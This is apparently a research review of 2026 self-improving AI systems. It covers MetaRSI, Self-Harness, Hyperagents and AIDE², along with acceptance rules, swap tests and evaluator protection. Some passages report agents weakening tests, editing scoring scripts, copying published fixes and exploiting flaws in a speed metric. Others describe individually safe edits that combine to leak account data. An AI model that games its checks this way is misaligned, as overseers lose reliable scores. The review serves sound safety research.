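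The psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens described human memory in similar terms in 1990. They distinguished two flows of information between an object level and a meta level. *Monitoring* carries information up to the meta level, and *control* carries instructions down. A student is monitoring when she notices that she can't recall a word, and exercising control when she then decides to study it longer. In the 2026 designs, failure records flow up and edits flow down. The designs also add a fixed test that determines whether an edit is kept.

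### MetaRSI's three operators

MetaRSI, which Tan and colleagues released in September 2026, treats a system as its data, weights and harness, and gives each part its own operator. All three operators go through the same seven stages:

1. *Observe*: code collects the inputs that the operator has declared.
2. *Diagnose*: a language model explains the failures.
3. *Propose*: the model suggests a change and predicts its effect.
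4. *Validate*: code rejects any change outside the operator's write surface.
5. *Execute*: code applies the change in an isolated copy.
6. *Select*: code scores the candidates and applies the promotion rule.
7. *Export*: code stores the result with its evidence and cost.

The model therefore works only on the second and third stages, and fixed code decides whether each change was good. The model can still influence these decisions indirectly, because its diagnosis determines which candidates are tested.

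The *data operator* turns records of past attempts into training examples. In one role, the model writes a question and an answer. In another, it solves the question without seeing that answer. The system discards the example if the answers never agree. Because both roles use the same model, agreement shows that the model is consistent but doesn't establish that the answer is correct.

The *harness operator* edits the system prompt, the memory, the built-in tools, the stored skills and any external tools. For every patch, it must state the failure being addressed, the expected effect and the risks. The *model operator* trains a small set of added weights, starting from the same original model each time and using all the examples collected so far. A new harness or set of weights replaces the old one only if it scores higher than the best version so far.

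These operators use resources at different times. A rule in the prompt takes up space in the model's input on every task, while training uses computation once, upfront. The shop could therefore add a rule to write dates with the year first, collect correct answers produced under that rule, train the model on them and then delete the rule. MetaRSI would rerun the tests after the deletion and restore the rule if accuracy fell.

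### Why one ordering is invalid

The order of the shop's steps matters because an operator may use only evidence compiled since the system's behaviour last changed. Tan and colleagues apply this condition to every ordered pair of different operators.

| Order | Valid? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data, then harness | Yes | Writing examples doesn't change behaviour, so the failure records are still accurate |
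| Data, then model | Yes | The examples are newer than the last change in behaviour |
| Harness, then data | Yes | The system repeats its tests after the edit, which gives the data operator new records |
| Model, then data | Yes | The system repeats its tests after training |
| Model, then harness | Yes | The harness operator reads the same new test records |
| Harness, then model | No | Training needs examples, and the latest ones are older than the harness edit |

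The condition also rules out two training steps in a row. The condition depends on an engineering choice, since MetaRSI repeats its tests automatically after each change but produces examples only when the data operator runs. If MetaRSI also rebuilt the examples automatically, all six orders would be valid, although this would amount to inserting a data step. Even a valid training step uses some old evidence, because the cumulative dataset includes examples from earlier versions.

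### What the experiments found

Tan and colleagues tested MetaRSI on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. The model played every role in its own improvement. Each method had the same budget. The figures are percentages averaged over five runs. Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests command-line tasks, SWE-bench Pro tests software repair, GPQA tests graduate-level science (here with 100 hard questions), and AIME tests competition mathematics.

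| Method | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Pro | GPQA | AIME | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 23.6 | 10.3 | 71.2 | 55.0 | – |
| Data operator only | 27.4 | 12.4 | 73.8 | 57.7 | 2.8 |
| Model operator only | 27.0 | 14.0 | 75.4 | 59.3 | 3.9 |
| Harness operator only | 29.4 | 14.9 | 78.8 | 63.3 | 6.6 |
| Random valid order | 28.1 | 13.6 | 75.8 | 60.7 | 4.5 |
| Fixed order: data, model, harness | 30.3 | 15.3 | 79.4 | 64.3 | 7.3 |
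| Fixed routing rule | 30.8 | 14.9 | 79.6 | 64.0 | 7.3 |
| MetaRSI | 31.9 | 19.5 | 83.8 | 68.3 | 10.9 |

Using all three operators in a random valid order was worse than spending the whole budget on the harness, so an order can satisfy the freshness condition and still waste resources. MetaRSI's scheduler, a language-model agent that chooses the next step from the latest results, gained 3.6 points more on average than either fixed scheme. Tan and colleagues attribute this lead to the choice of order, but part of it may come from the scheduler's ability to rewrite the instructions that the operators use to diagnose failures. The lead was about 4 points on three benchmarks but only 1.1 on Terminal-Bench, or about one of its 89 tasks.

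The team also ran the data and harness operators on six leading models whose weights they could not change. On Terminal-Bench, the models gained 5.6 to 9.2 points in the first round, 7.3 on average. A second round added an average of 2.8 points and a third added 1.2. Over the three rounds, the average score rose from 80.0 to 91.3 per cent.

All these benchmarks have answers that a program can check. Tan and colleagues' survey of 45 recent self-improving systems found that 69 per cent used a machine-checkable target, such as a test suite, an answer key or a numerical objective. In a second count, of 55 improvement loops in 22 subject areas, 53 relied on automatic tests, simulations or attempts to reproduce a published result. Areas where checking is harder had fewer loops, even after allowing for how well models perform in them. Tan and colleagues assigned the difficulty ratings themselves,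 but the pattern is plausible because a loop is slow and expensive if an expert must judge every candidate.

### Self-Harness and its acceptance rule

*Self-Harness*, released in June 2026, studies the harness operator alone. A fixed model attempts a set of *held-in* tasks, and the system groups failures that share the same cause and underlying behaviour. The model then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one group. The system tests every edit on the held-in tasks and on *held-out* tasks, whose records the model never sees.

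Let Δ_in and Δ_out be the changes in the number of tasks passed on the two sets. The system accepts an edit if

Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_out ≥ 0 and at least one of them is above 0.

An edit that gains ten held-in tasks but loses one held-out task fails this test, even though it raises the total number of solved tasks by nine. The table shows success rates on the held-out tasks before and after the whole process. AppWorld consists of everyday tasks that involve several applications.

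| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5 → 61.9% | 34.8 → 40.9% | 45.6 → 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8 → 38.1% | 18.2 → 39.4% | 20.0 → 44.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.9 → 57.1% | 48.5 → 50.0% | 41.1 → 77.8% |

The accepted edits addressed each model's recurring mistakes. MiniMax M2.5 often explored for too long, so its new harness included instructions to create the required file early and to change approach after 50 tool messages. Qwen3.5 repeated commands that had failed, and its new harness included a rule against retrying a command with the same parameters.

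The rule doesn't require an improvement larger than chance could produce. A useless edit that randomly changes ten results, six held-in and four held-out, has a 33 per cent chance of passing. That is not much below the 38 per cent calculated earlier for a rule that requires only a higher total. The designers ran each candidate twice, which reduces the effect of random variation but doesn't remove it.

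The held-out tasks are also not an independent test of the final harness. As Wei and colleagues point out, Self-Harness uses the same held-out tasks for every acceptance decision, so part of any rise on those tasks comes from selection. GLM-5's improvement of 36.7 points on AppWorld is probably too large for selection alone to explain, but its improvement on SWE-bench Verified is one more success in 66 attempts.

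### What can a fixed model reach?

An acceptance rule can only choose among the edits that the model proposes. How far a system can improve therefore also depends on which harnesses its write surface allows and which of them its proposer finds. Gan, Gong and Liu (2026), in *Harness Evolution as Learning*, divide a harness's shortfall into three parts. If R is the expected error, then

R(installed) − R(ideal) = [R(best possible) − R(ideal)] + [R(best on the data) − R(best possible)] + [R(installed) − R(best on the data)]

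The "best possible" harness is the best one of the permitted kind, and the "best on the data" is the one that fits the available feedback best. Suppose an ideal assistant would make no errors, the best possible harness would have an error rate of 5 per cent, the best on the shop's data has 8 per cent, and the installed one has 12 per cent. The write surface then accounts for 5 percentage points of the installed harness's error rate, limited data for 3, and imperfect search for 4, which is the most a better search could remove.

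Gan and colleagues tested the first part with Claude Haiku 4.5 acting as a personal assistant. An instruction in the harness to end text messages with the user's first name cut violations from 100 per cent to zero. But with an instruction to keep a running total of payments to each person, the model still broke the rule 44 per cent of the time. Adding a short program that checked the total and made the model try again reduced observed violations to zero. A write surface limited to text would have excluded this program.

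Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, ask when improvement has to level off. Let V₀ be the initial quality of a system's work, B the highest quality it can reach, and ηₜ the expected gain in round t. Then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

If the shop's assistant starts at 60 per cent and can't exceed 85, all its future gains add up to at most 25 points, so they must eventually shrink towards zero. Rewriting the harness might raise that limit without changing the weights. For example, an agent could write a script that runs tests in isolation, which would let it check fixes it couldn't check before. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that the limit can be raised in this way, but only up to a final ceiling set by the weights. They conclude that a developer who reassesses a system only after retraining its model could miss a large change in what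 the system can do.

This practical conclusion is sound, and the gains from Self-Harness support it. The mathematics adds less, because if quality means a success rate, it can't exceed 100 per cent, and the gains must eventually shrink whether or not the set of possible harnesses grows. The ceiling set by the weights could also be very high, since a harness can contain any program, including one that does most of the task itself.

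The data don't settle the question either, because the amount of code changed fell steadily from one commit to the next both in 401 development sessions with AI agents and in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose a more direct experiment, which they have not run. It would keep the model fixed, add one capability to the harness at a time, and measure how many more tasks the system could solve.

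Cai and colleagues define reachability as a probability. A proposed edit qualifies if it improves results on failed tasks enough without changing results on the other tasks too much. If each proposal qualifies with probability P, the chance that at least one of N independent proposals qualifies is 1 − (1 − P)ᴺ. With P = 0.05 and N = 20, this is 64 per cent, and no acceptance rule can have a higher chance of installing a qualifying edit. The actual chance is lower because measurement error causes some qualifying edits to be missed. If only 2 per cent of proposals qualify by a wide enough margin, and the measurements are reliable with 95 per cent probability, the chance of installing one is at least 32 per cent.

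P can also change after each edit. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which the first accepted edit improves the agent, but the edited agent never proposes another qualified edit. An acceptance rule based only on current performance would not detect this.

### The October and November frameworks

Wei and colleagues' framework appeared in October 2026. They prove bounds on generalisation, retention and acceptance, but nothing about which harnesses a system can reach, and they run no experiments of their own. Shah and Kathrotia, whose framework appeared in November, test their design on held-out tasks but prove no theorems.

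Wei and colleagues' first bound concerns *generalisation*, or how well measured performance predicts performance on new tasks. It depends on how much the final harness's loss on a task would change if another task replaced it in the evidence and every later update were rerun. If the loss changes by at most 0.03 on average, the measured and true losses differ by at most 0.03 in expectation. A single run can still have a larger gap, and even a small edit can change the loss substantially, since changing one line can affect every answer.

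The second bound concerns *retention*, meaning continued success on earlier kinds of task. If each update u raises the loss on an earlier kind of task by at most εᵤ, the total increase is at most the sum of the εᵤ. The bound doesn't prevent small increases from adding up, as in bio-creep, so someone still has to measure performance on each kind of task after each update.

The third bound covers *acceptance*. Suppose the system tests up to K candidates in each of T rounds, using m new tasks per round. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

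true change in loss ≤ measured change + √(2 ln(KT/δ)/m)

The system accepts a candidate only if the right-hand side is below zero. With four candidates per round, ten rounds and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.116 for 1,000 tasks and 0.037 for 10,000, so an edit must reduce the measured loss by more than 11.6 or 3.7 points respectively. The guarantee covers only the average over all earlier kinds of task, so performance on one kind can still get worse. If the evaluator's estimate of each harness's loss may be wrong by up to η, the measured loss must fall by a further 2η.

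Wei and colleagues report results from other work instead of running their own experiment. In one comparison on spreadsheet tasks, the small model GPT-5.4-nano reached 77.6 per cent after a system revised its harness and written skills. The larger GPT-5.5 reached 76.2 per cent with a different method that revised only its skills. The comparison did not control for cost.

Shah and Kathrotia started with a 142-line harness that solved 2 of 40 held-out repair tasks from SWE-bench Lite. They compared several ways of improving it for Gemini 3.8 Flash, then ran the resulting harnesses unchanged with Gemini 4 Argon.

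| Harness | Solved with Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tokens per task with Gemini 3.8 Flash | Solved with Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 of 40 | 114,800 | 4 of 40 |
| Written rules added | 1 of 40 | 60,500 | 6 of 40 |
| All four parts rewritten, no acceptance test | 17 of 40 | 451,600 | 12 of 40 |
| One part changed at a time, with acceptance test | 16 of 40 | 46,700 | 15 of 40 |

The acceptance test didn't make the harness more accurate for the model it was developed on. Its main benefit was lower token use, since the gated harness used about a tenth as many tokens as the free rewrite and solved only one task fewer. Finding the gated harness took 100 task attempts, compared with 24 for the free rewrite. The test rejected an edit that raised the limit on the agent's turns from 12 to 18, because the edit improved results on the development tasks but lowered them on separate validation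 tasks and exceeded the token limit. With only eight validation tasks, this decision doesn't have much statistical support.

The experiment also supports Gan and colleagues' distinction between text and code. One written rule prohibited finishing with an empty or untested fix, but such finishes rose from 15 to 30 per cent on the 20 held-out tasks from a project that the search had not used. There were none with the gated harness, which enforced a similar rule in code.

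### Edits that are unsafe together

In the earlier example of the shop's two edits, the new lookup tool did harm on its own but helped once the prompt had changed. Edits that work on their own can also fail together. Shah and Kathrotia describe one edit that shortens the output of commands and another that adds a check on error messages. When both are applied, the first can remove the text that the second needs.

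Similar interactions can affect safety. Suppose one edit adds Bob to the list of people who may see stored account details, and another saves a new bank account's details in memory. Bob can't see those details after only the first edit, because they haven't been saved, or after only the second, because he has no access. After both edits he can see them, although neither edit was unsafe when the system tested it.

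Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for pairs of updates to memory, prompts, skills and tools that were safe separately but unsafe together. The updates came from established improvement methods and were not designed to do harm. The team ran the model Qwen3-32B with neither update, with each one alone and with both. They counted a failure only if the agent was safe with neither update and with each one alone, each update alone preserved the agent's usefulness, and the combination caused a violation.

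| Benchmark | Unsafe pairs | Unsafe sets of three |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | Not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

In the sets of three, each update was safe alone and every pair was safe together, so even testing all pairs would have missed the problem. Because of the large differences between benchmarks, these percentages don't estimate how often such failures occur in deployed systems, but they show that ordinary updates can cause them.

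Self-Harness can accept several edits in the same round and merge them. Its published algorithm tests each edit separately but has no acceptance test for the merged version, so it could install edits that pass on their own but are dangerous together. Adding edits one at a time would help, because each test would include the edits already installed. These tests would still miss a dangerous combination that no test task triggered.

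There are too many combinations of memory, prompts and tools to test them all. If each component has 10 stored items, there are 1,300 ways to combine items from at least two components, and each new item adds another 120. Zhang and colleagues instead keep a map of combinations that might be dangerous. Just before an action, a monitor checks only those that the action would bring together. It checked 20 to 34 per cent of proposed actions and reduced the rate of unsafe combinations to at most 1.27 per cent.

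### Should the evaluator stay out of reach?

MetaRSI, Self-Harness and the October and November frameworks all prevent the system from modifying its final evaluator. One can object that such systems are not fully self-modifying. A Gödel machine can rewrite even its proof searcher, whereas MetaRSI can never change its invariants, such as its final tests. In Koch's terms, MetaRSI can reach the structural regime but not the evaluative one.

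Preventing a system from editing its evaluator also prevents it from making the evaluator faster or correcting the evaluator's mistakes. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that "a fixed verifier is a fixed ceiling" and expect a system's errors to accumulate in areas the verifier doesn't check.

They reply that a higher score may then mean only that the test got easier, as with the shop's editable test file, and that no amount of testing inside the loop can distinguish this from a real improvement. The theorems also depend on this protection. Wei and colleagues' retention bound adds up changes in one fixed measure of loss, and if the measure changed partway through, the sum would no longer describe a change in performance. Shah and Kathrotia cite audits in which self-improving agents weakened tests, suppressed error codes or edited scoring scripts they could write to.

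The Gödel machine also has limits on what it can modify. It can't alter its clock or the laws of its hardware, and it can change how it judges later rewrites only after proving that the change is worthwhile by its present utility function. Tests can't replace that proof, because a finite set of them can't show that a new evaluator will judge every later candidate properly. These systems do modify less of themselves than the Gödel machine, but letting them change their evaluators without such a proof would leave their scores and guarantees without a basis.

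Even when the evaluator is protected, an agent can exploit its weaknesses without altering it, for example by finding the published fix in a project's version history instead of solving the problem. Shah and Kathrotia therefore removed that history from their test environment. Tan and colleagues go too far when they claim that any gain reported with a protected evaluator is a gain in capability.

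One compromise lets the system improve its everyday tests while the final evaluator stays fixed. MetaRSI's design permits this between final evaluations. People can then revise the final evaluator, but they can directly compare scores from before and after the revision only if they run both versions of the system on the same test.

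## Does a system gain more when it can also edit its improver?

Keeping the evaluator fixed doesn't settle whether a system should be able to edit its *improver*, which here means the procedure that reads past results and proposes changes. Liu and colleagues point out that a system can have an editable improver without an editable evaluator or acceptance rule. The shop could let its operator rewrite the instructions for diagnosing wrong answers without giving the operator access to the test questions. The hypothesis to test is that a system with an editable improver produces better later improvements than one with a fixed improver, given the same resources.

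### How to test an improver

A rising task score doesn't support this claim, because a fixed improver can also raise the score round after round. Shrinking gains don't refute it either. Suppose the shop's original improver raises the assistant's success rate from 60 to 70 per cent. The system then revises the improver, which raises the rate from 70 to 76. The second gain is smaller, but the remaining questions are harder. To compare the two improvers, the shop has to run both from the same starting points:

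| Improver | Result from a 60% start | Result from a 70% start | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 73% | 6.5 points |
| Revised | 74% | 76% | 10 points |

The revised improver does better from both. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, call this comparison a *swap test*. *Skill^∞* (2026) turns the same idea into a formula for scoring an improver m on an improvement task q:

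g(m, q) = S(s*(m)) − S(s₀)

Here s₀ is the starting version, s*(m) is the version that m produces within the budget for q, and S is the success rate on q's tasks. The improver's overall score is its average gain over many such tasks, as in the last column of the table.

A convincing test needs several controls:

- An *equal budget* has to include the cost of revising the improver.
- A *frozen-improver baseline* is a second run from the same start, in which the original improver makes every edit. It shows whether revising the improver pays off over a whole run, while the swap test shows whether the revised improver is better.
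- *New tasks* are necessary because an improver may only have stored facts about the old ones.
- *Several rounds and repeated runs* guard against luck. To show acceleration, the improver's advantage has to grow from one swap test to the next.

Few studies meet these conditions. Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies, 90 of which described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four compared earlier and later improvers from identical starting points with the same budget.

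*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring each successor to make a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer needed, or a larger one with the same resources. For improvements of a fixed size, the work needed can't keep falling forever. If the first takes 100 steps and each later one takes at least one step fewer than the one before, there can be at most 99 reductions.

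### Hyperagents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a fixed procedure determines what agents change about themselves. The DGM also relies on the assumption that agents that do well on their tasks are good at improving themselves. This assumption is plausible for programming tasks, but an agent that learned to write better poems wouldn't necessarily get better at editing code.

The design in Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' *Hyperagents* (2026), first released in March and revised in November, doesn't need this assumption. A *hyperagent* is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the tasks, and a meta agent, which can edit any part of the program, including itself. The system keeps the DGM's archive, but each parent's meta agent now decides what to change in a copy of the whole program. If the copy later becomes a parent, its own meta agent makes the next edit. The initial meta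 agent has little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code. The language model, the evaluator and the tasks stay fixed, as does the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. This rule is similar to the DGM's and doesn't score the meta agent directly, so a program with a better meta agent has no advantage in selection until its descendants score well.

On the Polyglot programming benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, about as much as the DGM, which rose from 14.2 to 30.7. An editable improver therefore brought no clear benefit where the DGM's assumption is most plausible. Zhang and colleagues then tested agents in two other domains, predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median test scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, over five runs of 100 rounds.

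| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0 | 0 |
| DGM with instructions that people adapted to each domain | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, initial meta agent makes every edit | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0 | 0.116 |

Hyperagents did significantly better than the frozen-improver baseline (fifth row) in both domains. But the zeros exaggerate the difference in paper review, because the initial agent scored 0 only for not answering in the required format, and tossing a coin would score about 0.5. The robot scores are better evidence, since the frozen improver did produce working agents there. Hyperagents' lead over the adapted DGM, whose improver people had customised, was not statistically significant in either domain, so the editable improver did about as well as the customised one.

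The next experiment was close to a swap test. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents evolved on paper review and robot rewards and moved them to a new domain, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agent, let it produce new task agents for 50 rounds, and measured how much the best one improved on the starting agent.

| Starting task agent | Meta agent | Median gain (95% interval) |
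|---|---|---|
| Initial | Initial | 0 (0 to 0.130) |
| Evolved | Initial | 0.100 (0 to 0.560) |
| Initial | Evolved | 0.620 (0.550 to 0.660) |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.630 (0.540 to 0.630) |

Almost all of the benefit came from the evolved meta agent. Agents from the adapted DGM produced no gain in the new domain. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to general-purpose additions such as a tool for tracking scores across versions and a memory for conclusions. One hyperagent stored a note that version 55 was its most accurate reviewer but too harsh, that version 64 was more balanced, and that it should combine the two.

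This is good evidence that the evolved meta agents were better improvers than the initial one, but the initial one was a weak baseline. Its task agents usually scored exactly zero, which suggests that they still weren't answering in the right format. The experiment also gave each meta agent the same number of rounds without equalising the computation they used. An evolved meta agent can make more calls to the language model in each round, up to a time limit, and the comparison leaves out the computation used to evolve it.

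The advantage also shrank in longer runs where the meta agents could keep changing. After 200 rounds, hyperagents that started from evolved versions reached 0.640 on the grading task, while those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant. The earlier self-improvement gave the system a head start, but there is no clear evidence that it raised the final level.

### Many layers from one fixed operation

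Metaⁿ, a 2026 system by Kim, Lee, Jwa and Kang, never edits its improver. According to Envisioning's *Metaⁿ (Recursive Self-Improvement through Emergent Depth)* (2026), it applies a fixed operation, Ω, to a growing stack of layers. We can write this as

Lₖ₊₁ = Ω(L₀, …, Lₖ, records of their attempts)

where L₀ is the original problem solver. Each new layer contains a strategy for preparing tasks and a library of helper functions. Ω stays the same, but it has more code and more records to work from each time. The system stops adding layers when they no longer improve the validation score.

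The argument for this design is that systems that edit themselves have to leave part of their editing machinery unchanged to stay stable, which in practice limits them to a depth of about two. Metaⁿ went well beyond that depth. Its layers took on different roles, such as choosing a method for each task, although no prompt assigned these roles. It outperformed earlier self-improving agents on eight families of benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, a test designed so that memorised skills don't help, it was the only system in the comparison to score above zero. Most of the benefit of recursion came from the information each layer passed to the next.

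The depths are only loosely comparable, however, because Metaⁿ's depth counts layers of code and advice, whereas the limit of two concerns levels of editing, like the nested levels in MetaRSI. The same improver would produce all the layers, even if there were 100. The results show that a fixed improver can achieve a lot when it has better information, but they don't show whether an editable Ω would achieve more.

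### AIDE² and the ignition test

In AIDE², which the company Weco announced in July 2026, one agent rewrites another. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent edits a program to improve a measurable result, such as a model's accuracy, until it has spent a fixed amount of money. The agent sees a public score as it works, and the system then scores the version it chooses on hidden data. The agent's grade is its average hidden score over all tasks. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the grades and rewrites the best research agent so far. The new version replaces the old one only if it gets a higher grade.

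Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or outperformed the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything used for selection. These benchmarks were a useful check because the outer agent could see the grades, so its rewrites might have overfit the selection tasks.

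Shorter prompts probably account for some of the gains. The first research agent sent the language model its full history at every step. The final one sent a summary, which made typical prompts 7 to 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for new attempts. The final agent also exploited flaws in a measure of program speed less often (in 32 per cent of test cases, compared with 55 per cent for the first agent), although the grade didn't measure this.

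The engineers' agent drove the outer loop in this run, so all seven improvements came from a fixed improver. In what they call the *ignition test*, Srikanth and colleagues put an evolved agent, version 47, in charge of the outer loop to see whether it would do better than the engineers' agent. Each rewrote the same starting research agent in three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 for version 47 and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. Version 47 approached its final level in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the engineers' agent, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs each too few to show that either is better.

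Weco correspondingly claims only Level 1 on its own four-level scale, which 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) describes in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI 'teach itself'?"). At Level 0, a self-improvement loop works, but people can make improvements faster. At Level 1, the loop is more cost-effective than human engineering. Level 2 requires the improved agent to be a better improver, and Level 3 requires progress to accelerate on the same budget.

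### Learned metacognition or a fixed loop?

In *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue that agents need to control and revise their own learning. *Metacognition* is a psychological term for thinking about one's own thinking. In their account, it involves knowing one's abilities and the available ways of learning, planning what and how to learn, and evaluating whether the plan worked. They call it *intrinsic* when the agent makes these decisions while it learns, and *extrinsic* when people fix the procedure in advance.

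They expect extrinsic procedures to fail in two situations. The agent may enter a domain where the procedure doesn't work. For example, training on answers known to be correct can help with mathematics but doesn't carry over easily to fine motor skills. The agent may also outgrow the procedure, as when it learns to produce solutions that it can't reliably check.

Liu and van der Schaar's main positive example is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. It chose which skills to learn next and outperformed versions that followed an expert's curriculum. But how it learned each skill was fixed, so the example supports letting an agent choose what to learn, not letting it rewrite how it learns. They acknowledge that the case for intrinsic metacognition still needs systematic comparisons. They also want people and agents to share control.

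An agent given this freedom may not use it well. Turing Post, an AI newsletter, describes a study in which agents carried out 5,111 training runs on other models. The agents raised average benchmark scores from 10.4 to 23.0 per cent, but they tried a different training strategy in only about 2 per cent of cases. Memory and feedback improved the scores but didn't lead the agents to reconsider their strategy. The quality of the underlying model also matters. *Dalek* (2026) notes that STOP, the early system that applied an improver to itself, got better over successive rounds with GPT-4 and worse with weaker models.

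Testing also takes much less work when the improver is fixed. Suppose the shop needs 100 answers to test one edit to its assistant. Testing one edit to the improver requires a whole search, which takes 5,000 answers if the search tests 50 edits. The result is also noisy, since another search might find different edits. If the shop accepts a bad improver by mistake, every later proposal may be worse.

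One compromise is to revise the improver less often. In *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026), Wang, Yan and colleagues update an agent's task skills every round but revise the improver only after a set number of rounds, using the accumulated results. This method outperformed, on three benchmarks, a version that evolved only the task skills.

The improver may also matter less than the evidence it receives. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) replaced the entire meta agent with an independently written one and kept the evidence and the acceptance test the same. The result changed by 1.45 percentage points, well within the variation between two runs of an identical system. The two meta agents made similar repairs, but both were already competent, so the experiment doesn't rule out gains from improving a poor one.

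These arguments for a fixed improver are separate from the argument for a fixed evaluator. Hyperagents, for example, combine an editable improver with a fixed evaluator. A fixed evaluator limits how far a system can improve. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes improving the evaluators alongside the agents to get past this limit, but scores from different rounds then no longer share a common standard.

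### Do the gains accelerate?

MetaRSI provides the most direct evidence over several rounds. Tan and colleagues ran the original improver and a revised one on the same system with the same budget. The system gained 4.9 points on average with the original and 7.2 with the revised one. Over five rounds, the first of which came before the revision, the total gain was 20.7 points without the revision and 26.2 with it. The revised improver produced a larger gain in each round after the first, but the gains still shrank. From the second round to the fifth, they fell from 4.9 to 0.7 points per round without the revision and from 7.2 to 1.4 with it.

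This doesn't prove that the improver had stopped getting better, because the remaining tasks may have been harder. Only a new swap test in each round could show whether it had. Revisions to the improver also had a separate budget, so using the same resources for ordinary improvements might have closed some of the gap.

These results are consistent with the conclusion of the September 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that reliable acceleration, the harder part of Yampolskiy's highest level, has not been established. The survey identifies feedback quality, interactions between updates and independent validation as the main constraints. The November version of *Hyperagents* also does not claim to have established acceleration.

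Laboratory-wide estimates of AI's effect on research speed, such as Google DeepMind's of October 2026, measure the progress of a whole organisation, including its researchers and its spending on computing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models such an organisation. In that model, delays and increasingly difficult research can offset gains from better AI, so an improver could pass every swap test without speeding up the laboratory's research.
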